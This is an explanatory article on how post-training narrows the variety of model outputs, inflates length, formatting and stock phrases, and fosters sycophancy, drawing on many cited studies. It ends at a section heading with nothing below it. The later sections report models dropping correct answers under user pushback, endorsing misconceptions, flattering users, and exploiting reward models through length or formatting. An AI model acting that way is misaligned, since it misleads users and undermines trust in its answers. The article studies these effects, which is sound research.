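tuned probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the exponent is 4. Suppose raters find two jokes equally funny, but the base model tells the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Raising these shares to the fourth power gives 0.1296 and 0.0256, and dividing each by their sum gives about 0.84 and 0.16. If β is 0.1 instead, the exponent is 7 and the first joke's share rises to 0.94.

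To check whether raters have this taste, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. Both answers in each pair had the same rating for correctness. Raters still tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer that base models assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other.

That is good evidence of a tendency, but the tendency may not be pure bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may be both more likely and more helpful. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the per-token figure is an average, the same preference would give a 100-token answer an exponent of only about 1.03 at β = 0.2. The worked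 example would therefore be more realistic for one-word answers than for stories.

Raters' preference for familiar text also matters only when raters, or a reward model trained on their ratings, score the outputs. It can't directly explain a loss of variety during SFT, or during RLVR when a program does the scoring.

### Which stage loses the variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss through 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. Their main measure converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and averages the distance between pairs. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

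| Line of models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training in the same order, so the method alone can't explain why they lost variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues point to the data. The SFT examples for Think came from only two teacher models, while those for Instruct came from a broader set of sources. Think had little variety left by the time it reached DPO.

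The comparison is complicated because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, which had already been through SFT. The broader data restored some of the variety that the narrower data had removed, leaving the 38% loss. This shows that further SFT can widen a model's answers, but it doesn't show how much variety Instruct would have lost if it had started from the base model.

Neither the objective nor raters' taste easily explains the RL-Zero result. These models were trained without a KL penalty, so nothing in the objective should have preserved the variety of their answers, yet they kept nearly all of it, perhaps because training had not changed them much. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K mathematics problems on one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The formulas describe the model that training would produce if it fully optimized the objective, and RL-Zero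 may have stopped far short of that.

Counting different words would have hidden much of the loss. In stories, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Turning off its written reasoning didn't restore the variety on most tasks, so the loss came from the model's weights and not only from reasoning before it answered.

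Other studies disagree about which stage reduces variety most. Karouzos and colleagues cite Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), who found that variety in story writing fell most at DPO, and Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that SFT had little effect on linguistic diversity. In *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), the variety of OLMo 2 7B's answers fell at every stage after the base model (SFT, DPO and RLVR).

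Researchers disagree about which training stage reduces variety partly because they measure the loss differently. Zhang and colleagues scored the variety of poems from Tülu 3 70B at 45.4 for the base model, 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. SFT caused the larger drop in points, but DPO removed about half of the remaining score. Researchers who start with the SFT model will see only the second drop and may blame preference training for the whole loss.

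### What pretraining had already taught

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for the cause earlier in training. They first gave Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, after every stage of tuning. Answers were already very similar after SFT, and DPO and RLVR made them only slightly more so. The requests with the most uniform answers after SFT were nearly the same as those with the most uniform answers after later stages. These results are consistent with SFT either creating the sameness or exposing something already there.

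To tell these apart, they tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors used the format "[topic] is a [something]" but covered none of the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. When asked for 100 metaphors on each topic, the model still had a clear favourite for every topic except hope, such as a river for time. None of the 30 metaphors mentioned rivers, so the model can't have copied that choice from them.

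Next they added a single metaphor for each test topic and trained the model again. When the metaphor contained the model's most common image for the topic, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new answers. When it contained the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1% to 12%. When it compared the topic to food, as in "Time is a sandwich", the model didn't use the comparison at all and usually kept its original image.

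Prompting alone produced a similar effect in base models. Llama's base model completed "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" with metaphors ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." was added in front, it compared time to a river 87% of the time. With the same opening, Olmo 3's base model compared time to a thief in 85% of cases, and Qwen3's did so in 76%.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that tuning reveals and amplifies preferences from pretraining but doesn't introduce new ones. The evidence that it amplifies existing preferences is strong, at least for metaphors, but the claim that it can't introduce one is too broad. When they repeated the sandwich metaphor in the training data, the model learned it after five to seven copies, a tiny share of even their small training set. Commercial SFT data is far larger, and a habit of its writers or of a teacher model could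 easily appear more than seven times.

Another possible explanation for the prompting result is that a cheerful opening leads a base model to imitate the chatbot answers in its pretraining text. Some of what looks like a preference from pretraining would then come from the tuning of earlier models. Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar happened with Qwen3, which needed the least prompting to converge.

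These results are compatible with Karouzos and colleagues' finding that the data matters. Pretraining can determine which answer is most likely, while SFT and DPO determine how much more likely it is than the others. That also fits the formulas, which start from the base model's probabilities. But the dominant metaphor sometimes changed between the base, SFT and finished versions of Llama 3.1, so a base model may give several answers high probability, and tuning can affect which of them becomes dominant.

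### A river in every answer

If models trained on similar text learn to favour similar answers, different companies' models should repeat each other as well as themselves. Jiang, Chai and colleagues made this argument in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) and warned of a long-term threat to human creativity. In their leading example, they asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one around a river and one around a weaver.

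Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They used another model to label the metaphors in each of the 750 answers. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Many other metaphors appeared less often. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some answers offered several metaphors.

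They found the same pattern in 2,150 answers that the original team had shared with them. A river appeared in 90.2% of those answers and weaving in only 3.3%. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but correcting it hardly makes the models look more original. Among the newer models' answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river. Much of the variety in less common metaphors came from five models that tended to offer several options in one answer.

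Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism of the measurements is more serious. Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which typically score about 0.11. But any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even between same-prompt answers that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of all same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, so there is still some convergence, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggested.

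Time was also a favourable example, as it was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Neither team has a human baseline, so nobody can tell whether the models are less varied than people. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and perhaps most would do so if asked for a metaphor on the spot. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but didn't use it because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

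### When the loss is only a loss of errors

A base model's answers vary partly because so many of them are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two kinds of variety by measuring it first among all 16 answers and then only among the correct ones. This is how much of the loss was a real narrowing of correct answers:

| Task | Share of the loss |
|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83% |
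| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, the tuned models mostly stopped making mistakes, so someone who wants one working function has lost nothing. On IFEval, a prompt might ask for a poem in exactly four lines, which many different answers could satisfy, and the tuned models lost much of that range.

Variety among correct answers is useful even in mathematics, because a developer can sample a model many times and take the most common answer, which is called voting. On GSM8K, voting added 24 points to the base model's accuracy and only 0.4 to Think's. Most of that difference is expected because Think was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison is between the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and Think with its reasoning turned off, which both scored about 49% on a set of algebra problems. The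 RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers, and voting added 15 points to its score and 7 to Think's.

Similarly, Think beat Instruct on HumanEval when each model had a single attempt, by 87.7% to 81.2%, but Instruct solved more problems when one success in 16 attempts was enough, by 98.2% to 95.7%. Repetition does more harm when a model's most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark on common misconceptions, taking the majority answer made every model less accurate.

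The conflict is clearest in stories. The base model's 16 stories for a prompt had about as much variety as 6.9 completely different stories, while the tuned models' had about as much as 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept almost all the variety but won only about half their comparisons. The judge never saw the full set of stories for a prompt, so its preferences don't measure variety across the set. The tuned model is the better choice for a parent who wants one bedtime story, but it may not be for an editor looking through many drafts for an unusual idea.

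The loss can also matter to people who ask a question only once. Think lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics. Each user would see a reasonable answer and have no cause to complain, but many users would receive much the same view. Karouzos and colleagues caution that their measures can detect that answers have become more alike, but not which opinions have gone missing.

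### Getting the variety back

The cheapest remedy is to ask for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes along with the probability of each. They argue that a request for one joke brings out the single most typical joke, while a request for a distribution brings out something closer to the range the model learned in pretraining. These are their average diversity scores across several models:

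| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Human raters ranked the three methods in the same order. For jokes, though, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or slightly worse than, simply asking for all the answers. Asking for several answers also lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models.

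On Tülu 3 70B after DPO, verbalized sampling recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety in poems, compared with 24% for ordinary requests. This result is hard to reconcile with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes made when a model is used can't fix the problem alone. They tested only one such change, turning off a model's reasoning, which doesn't involve asking for variety.

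Rewording a request may increase variety less than it seems to. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings, including one that told the model to work out what most models would write and then do something else. All five raised the measured variety. The most effective ones cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers their labelling model could classify. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, so some of the gain may have been new phrasing.

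Developers can instead change what they reward. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two terms, one controlling the spread of answers and the other the distance from the starting model. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that start out equally likely, setting the spread term to 1 produces a model that gives that answer 80% of the time, while setting it to 0.5 raises this to 94%. They found that a moderate setting worked best in practice, because quality began to fall when the spread was too great. Some disagreement among raters is error, and a model that reproduces it will sometimes give the worse answer.

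GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, gives a bonus to good answers that the starting model rarely produces. The bonus is just large enough that, if training reached its ideal result, all answers above a quality threshold would be equally likely. On the task of writing 1 or 2, the model learned in many runs to write both numbers almost equally often. In an open-ended chat test with Qwen3-1.7B, the better version of MARA raised the average number of distinct kinds of answer from the base model's 4.01 to 4.62, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it slightly. Variety did not improve on a measure based on meaning, so the gain depends on how variety is measured.

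Other methods change the preference data. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one called DivPO, which favours good but rare answers when choosing what to train on. This counters raters' taste for familiar answers more directly, since familiarity alone no longer gets an answer chosen.

All these methods need someone to decide how much variety is enough. Skobelev and colleagues use the variety in people's answers as the standard. They measure how often two answers to the same question match, and divide the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as varied as the people. If people split evenly between two options, two of their answers will match half the time. If a model chooses one option 90% of the time, two of its answers will match 82% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.64.

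They tested four small chat models on three large social surveys. Three of the four started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough SFT on real responses, all four came close to 1. On programming problems, some of the models began with more variety than human programmers, and SFT moved those towards the human level too. So SFT pulls a model towards the spread of its examples and doesn't have to narrow it. This helps explain why Olmo 3 Think had so little variety after SFT on examples from two teacher models.

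This remedy works best when developers have many human answers to the same kind of question, as they do for surveys. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports mostly limited gains from SFT and DPO on text written by human teachers. The exception was SFT on essay feedback, which broadened the model's range of teaching strategies. The model asked questions in 41.5% of its comments, compared with 27% for the teachers it had learned from. But some of these questions were stock phrases, such as "Why is this relevant?", which it repeated whether or not they suited the essay.

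## Whether length, formatting and stock phrases pass for quality

Tuned models often give answers that are similar in form as well as content. Many are long, with bulleted lists and the same few phrases. Critics suspect that raters and reward models give higher scores to answers with these features even when the answers are no better.

The suspected process starts with raters slightly preferring some surface feature, perhaps because it often accompanies a good answer. A reward model trained to predict their choices can detect this feature more easily than accuracy, so it relies on the feature too heavily. Tuning then raises the reward score in the easiest way available, which is a form of reward over-optimization, and users get more of the feature than any rater asked for.

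Even if the reward model copies raters perfectly, RLHF can turn a small preference into a large change in the model's answers, by the same arithmetic that reduces variety. Suppose 10% of a model's answers to a prompt contain a list, and 52% of raters prefer an answer with a list to an equally good one without. By the formula for RLHF's ideal result, the tuned model would use a list in 36% of its answers at β = 0.05 and in 86% at β = 0.02.

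### How much of the reward was length

Length is the best-documented case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used RLHF to tune 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of preference data: people's choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack) and machine-generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). They grouped answers by length, measured how much the reward rose within each group, and attributed the rest of the gain to longer answers.

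| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Training pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Wins against SFT, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against SFT, reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

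In the WebGPT data, raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, yet the reward model's scores correlated closely with length. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learned little from most pairs of answers. In most of the pairs the models learned easily, raters had preferred the longer answer.

The last two rows look bad for RLHF, since rewarding length alone worked about as well as rewarding predicted preference. The judges were OpenAI models standing in for people, and they may have been biased towards long answers too. But that can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT the model rewarded for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave 141 tokens and won only 48%. Training towards a target length, with a KL penalty, seems to have improved the answers in some other way.

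Better data sometimes solved the problem. When the researchers balanced the Stack pairs so that longer answers had no advantage, the tuned model averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before RLHF, and the judges preferred it to the ordinary RLHF model 57% of the time. Balancing failed for RLCD, whose reward model still scored longer answers higher, and for WebGPT, whose reward model became little better than guessing.

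More recent work suggests that the training method also matters. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, an EACL student workshop paper, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) tuned LLaMA 7B in several ways and had a larger model judge whether each answer was at least as concise as a reference answer. Models tuned with DPO or with KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, were often less concise than the SFT model. PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, tended to make answers more concise. An earlier PPO model trained on similar data had become wordier, and Janiak and colleagues suspect that the safety examples they added explain the difference.

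This comparison is weaker than it looks. Human annotators agreed with the AI judge about concision only 63.2% of the time, compared with 77.6% for factual accuracy. The team also set PPO's KL penalty to keep the model fairly close to its starting point, so PPO may have added fewer words partly because it changed the model less. The DPO and KTO models did very well on concision when summarising a text, which suggests they could still be brief when the task required it.

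### Taking style out of the rankings

If judges reward length, a developer can climb a leaderboard by making a model wordier. This was a known weakness of AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the length-controlled version fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. It then estimates how often the model would win if the lengths were equal. This adjustment raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and the one based on Chatbot Arena's user votes from 0.93 to 0.98.

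That is less reassuring than it seems, because the Arena's voters also have tastes in style. In 2024 GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, placed near the top of the Arena, while Claude ranked lower than many users expected. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined individual votes and pointed to the small model's "distinctive list-and-line-breaks-style" and to Claude refusing slightly too often.

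LMSYS, the group that then ran the Arena, responded with a correction for length and markdown, the simple code that produces headings, lists and bold text. The correction gives style its own term in the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that voters prefer A to B = σ(strength of A − strength of B + w × difference in style)

The votes determine w, and the ranking uses only the strengths. If model A beats model B 60% of the time, and its extra length and formatting are worth 0.3 on this scale, it would win about 53% of the time with style held equal. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported that this correction lowered GPT-4o-mini in the ranking and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later post from the same project, extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

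Neither correction is complete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) changed only the target length given to one model, and the model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score ranged from 23% to 29%. Arena, as the project is now called, warns that its analysis is observational, so a cheerful tone might just accompany better answers, and so might length. If a longer answer wins because it explains a step that the shorter one skipped, the correction discounts some real quality along with the padding.

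### Hedges and disclaimers

Developers sometimes ask raters to reward a habit such as hedging. InstructGPT's raters were told to reward humility, which may have taught the model to hedge in its answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin. Its developers didn't test this by training a second model on ratings from people without that instruction.

UltraFeedback is a public set of model answers from 2023 in which each request included a randomly chosen principle, such as honesty or helpfulness. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers by principle. Models told to be honest had 34% higher odds of writing "not X but Y" than models told to be helpful, and 15% higher odds of writing "rather than". Telling models to state how confident they were did not raise the odds of either phrase. A vague request for honesty can therefore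 produce more phrases that sound careful, though this experiment changed the prompts, not the training.

The team also had recent models write research papers from real titles and abstracts, then revise them after a critical review. They counted disclaimers that use "rather than" to qualify or defend the writer's own claims, such as "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". These made up 6% of GPT-6-sol's uses of "rather than" in first drafts and 26% after revision. For two Claude models, the share rose from 11% to 23%. The samples from 2019 papers contained no such disclaimers. In one set of examples, one annotator found 52% of the disclaimers and 9% of other uses annoying, and the other found 21% and 5% annoying.

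Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that preference data can't capture this drawback. A rater who sees one short answer may take a disclaimer as a sign of care, but someone reading a whole paper encounters it repeatedly.

### "Delve" and its relatives

Words such as "delve" became a popular sign of AI writing after ChatGPT's release. Juzek and Ward's *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) found that "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in scientific abstracts between 2020 and 2024. The paper did not settle whether human feedback contributed to the increase.

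In their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested this in two steps. They first had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, given the first half of each. The tuned model used "underscore" 125 times per million words, against 4 for the base model, and "nuanced" 51 times, against 0.6. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used all but one of those more often than the human writers had. But the tuned model had gone through SFT and safety training as well as DPO, so this step can't isolate the effect of training on preferences.

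In the second step, Juzek and Ward tested whether raters like such words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the overused words and one with few. In the 4,039 choices left after excluding careless responses, participants picked the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

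They treat this as a significant preference, but the evidence is weak. Their simpler test treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20 choices. Their regression allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but it tests whether the preference rate differs from zero rather than from 50%, the relevant comparison. Its figures imply a margin of error of about three points either way, so an even split remains possible. Participants also tended to reject abstracts containing "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. The researchers had removed "delve" from the test because people already associated it with AI.

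*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the argument from words to the habit of correcting a claim nobody made, as in "It's not X, it's Y". It says RLHF is probably the decisive cause, but acknowledges that it did not compare base models with tuned ones.

Zamaraeva and colleagues came closer to a direct test by studying "rather than", a phrase now about seven times as common in language-processing papers as in 2019. In two sets of human comparisons, answers containing the phrase had 37% and 24% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for length. Four open reward models also scored sentences higher with a "rather than" clause than with another clause of the same length. Yet when Tülu 3 8B wrote papers from 2026 abstracts, its use of the phrase fell from 0.44 times per 1,000 words after SFT to 0.22 after DPO and 0.21 after RLVR. Its own preference data slightly favoured the phrase, so a model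 doesn't always learn to use a phrase more often when raters prefer it. The test covered one small model and about 46 papers per stage. GPT-6-sol used the phrase roughly twice per 1,000 words, but nobody outside OpenAI can check its earlier stages.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Models also repeat stock details when they write fiction. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for 20,000 stories, using prompts such as "Write a story". Just over half the stories contained a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character called Elias.

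Hamilton and Mimno searched the training data of one of the models, from the Olmo 3 family, for 11 such words. At least one appeared in 3.0% of the SFT stories, 8.0% of the DPO stories and 10.9% of the reinforcement learning stories. The later stages could plausibly be the cause, but for DPO they counted only the preferred answers. If Elias was just as common in the rejected answers, DPO would have done little to make the model use the name more. They concluded that frequency in the data could not explain the pattern, and did not identify the cause.

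Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (November 2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. Two characters picked at random from one model's ordinary stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. Telling models to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Banning each model's 20 favourite names reduced repetition, but models developed new favourites, such as Hemlock for one Gemma model, and the share of English characters with real first names fell from 52% to 20%. Having the model propose several sets of names and rejecting those already in heavy use cut the rate of matching names to 0.4%.

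Mozo Quesada and colleagues attribute the repetition to alignment training, but they base this on other studies and didn't compare models before and after preference training. Preference training can also be used against repetition. The makers of one model they studied, a version of Gemma, had used a preference method to train it to avoid stock phrases. It stopped using the names they targeted but replaced them with others.

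### When style helps

The tuned style often serves a purpose. Numbered steps help someone follow instructions while installing software, and headings let a reader skip to the relevant part. A beginner may need explanation that an expert would call padding. Length can also be what the user asked for. Zamaraeva and colleagues requested papers of about 6,400 words, but Tülu 3 8B wrote only about 1,300 after SFT and 1,600 after its final stage.

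Users can also change much of the style with a one-sentence instruction. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked 12 models for essays, with and without an instruction to write plain prose. The instruction removed all headings, bullets and bold text from 11 models' essays and nearly all from the other's. It had less effect on punctuation. GPT-4.1's em dashes fell only from 10.6 to 9.1 per 1,000 words, while eight published human essays averaged 3.2, with a wide range.

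Tuning doesn't always add stylistic habits. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used a few em dashes, and Meta's tuned version used none. Freeburg attributes the difference to RLHF, but the comparison covers all of Meta's post-training.

Users who dislike lists can therefore ask for an answer without them, but they have no similarly easy way to avoid the name Elias. Asking also helps only people who notice the problem, and a reader who trusts a well-formatted wrong answer has no reason to ask for a plainer one.

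### Telling liking from benefit

Preference scores can't show whether a style helps readers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and AI models judge deliberately flawed answers, and found that those with factual errors were rated higher than those that were too short or ungrammatical. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Both papers give reason to distrust the ratings, but neither measured whether the answers helped readers.

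To test whether formatting helps readers or only pleases them, researchers could write the same correct content as plain prose and as a formatted list, then randomly assign each reader one version. They would measure what readers understood, how long they took, whether they could complete a task such as fixing a faulty function, and how much they liked the answer. If the list scored higher only on liking, raters would be rewarding its appearance.

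Length needs a slightly different test, because a longer answer usually contains more information. Researchers could compare a short answer with two longer ones of equal length, one that adds an explanation and one that adds only repetition. They would also need to vary whether the answer is right while keeping the style fixed, to see how often readers notice. With results from both tests, developers could decide which habits to train out and which to leave for users to adjust.

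## Whether training on approval produces flattery

Raters may favour an answer because it agrees with them, just as they may favour one because it is long or well formatted. A model trained on their approval could then learn sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted. Such a model might endorse a user's wrong opinion, abandon a correct answer because the user objects, or praise a poem more once the user claims to have written it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, describe another kind, social sycophancy, in which the model affirms the user's conduct or self-image. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply flatters the user even though it contradicts them.

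Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not a fault in itself. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement as flattery only when the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Similarly, a model should give up a wrong answer when challenged.

### What raters and reward models chose in 2023

The best-known early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), tested five assistants trained with human feedback: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. All five gave warmer feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions that the user claimed to like, and harsher feedback on those the user claimed to dislike. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of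 questions. When the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the most affected and GPT-4 the least. The assistants also often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

These tests show that the finished assistants were sycophantic, but they don't explain why. To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The labels predicted the raters' choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model did. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also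 favored truthfulness.

The researchers also compared flattering answers with truthful ones on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also generally preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

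This was a demanding test, because the researchers picked each flattering answer as the best of 4,096 attempts and the crowdworkers could not look anything up. But the crowdworkers were judging someone else's misconception, and people who held it themselves might have been more likely to prefer the flattering answer.

Reinforcement learning against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes increased during training. Yet using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude reduced both repetition of mistakes and agreement with wrong suggestions.

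### How much comes before preference training

Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues suspected that pretraining and SFT had contributed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open models through their training stages to find out how much. These are the percentages of sycophantic responses on three tests:

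| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a right answer when challenged | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
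| Flatters people who seek advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. SFT raised all six scores for opinions and advice, often by much more. The largest late increase, in Olmo 3's agreement with opinions, came during the reinforcement learning after DPO.

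The results depend on the test used. Yang and colleagues found small increases in undue agreement at Olmo 3's DPO stage, but *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found a jump at the same stage. Yang and colleagues' study is also a better test of the preference stage than of human approval, since Olmo 3 learned from AI models' preferences. Some of its SFT examples came from models that had already been through preference training, so some of the flattery it learned from them may have started with other companies' raters.

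### How a slight preference grows

Raters seem to prefer agreeable answers, but only slightly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta used an AI grader to score how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points for votes on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points for Community Alignment, a set of judgements from five countries.

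Much of this preference was appropriate, because it appeared where the user was right. The cases where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter are more worrying. In those cases, the gap was 23.4 points in the Arena data and 3.4 in Anthropic's, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. A general human love of flattery would not produce such different results, so who rates the answers and what developers ask them to judge must matter a good deal.

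As with bulleted lists, RLHF can turn a weak preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (a different group from the one that studied repeated games), work out when RLHF makes a model agree more often with a false belief. With β as the strength of the KL penalty, their result for the ideal tuned model is

change in the share of agreeing answers = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

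Here p is the share of answers that agreed with the user before tuning. The average of exp(reward / β) is m₁ for answers that agree and m₀ for answers that correct the user, and Z is its average over all answers. Sycophancy therefore grows whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers endorse a user's mistake, and each of these earns 0.1 more reward than a correction, which means about 52.5% of raters prefer the endorsement. After tuning, the model endorses the mistake 54% of the time at β = 0.1 and 76% of the time at β = 0.05. If it had endorsed the mistake only 1% of the time before tuning, it would do so 2.7% of the time afterward at β = 0.1, so training on approval does the most damage where the model was already unsure.

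Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user suggested something false, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest, so the same training can make a model more likely to correct some of a user's mistakes and more likely to agree with others.

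They also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because that person is more likely to share the misconception. They did not test this, but ChatGPT's users do rate answers to their own prompts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

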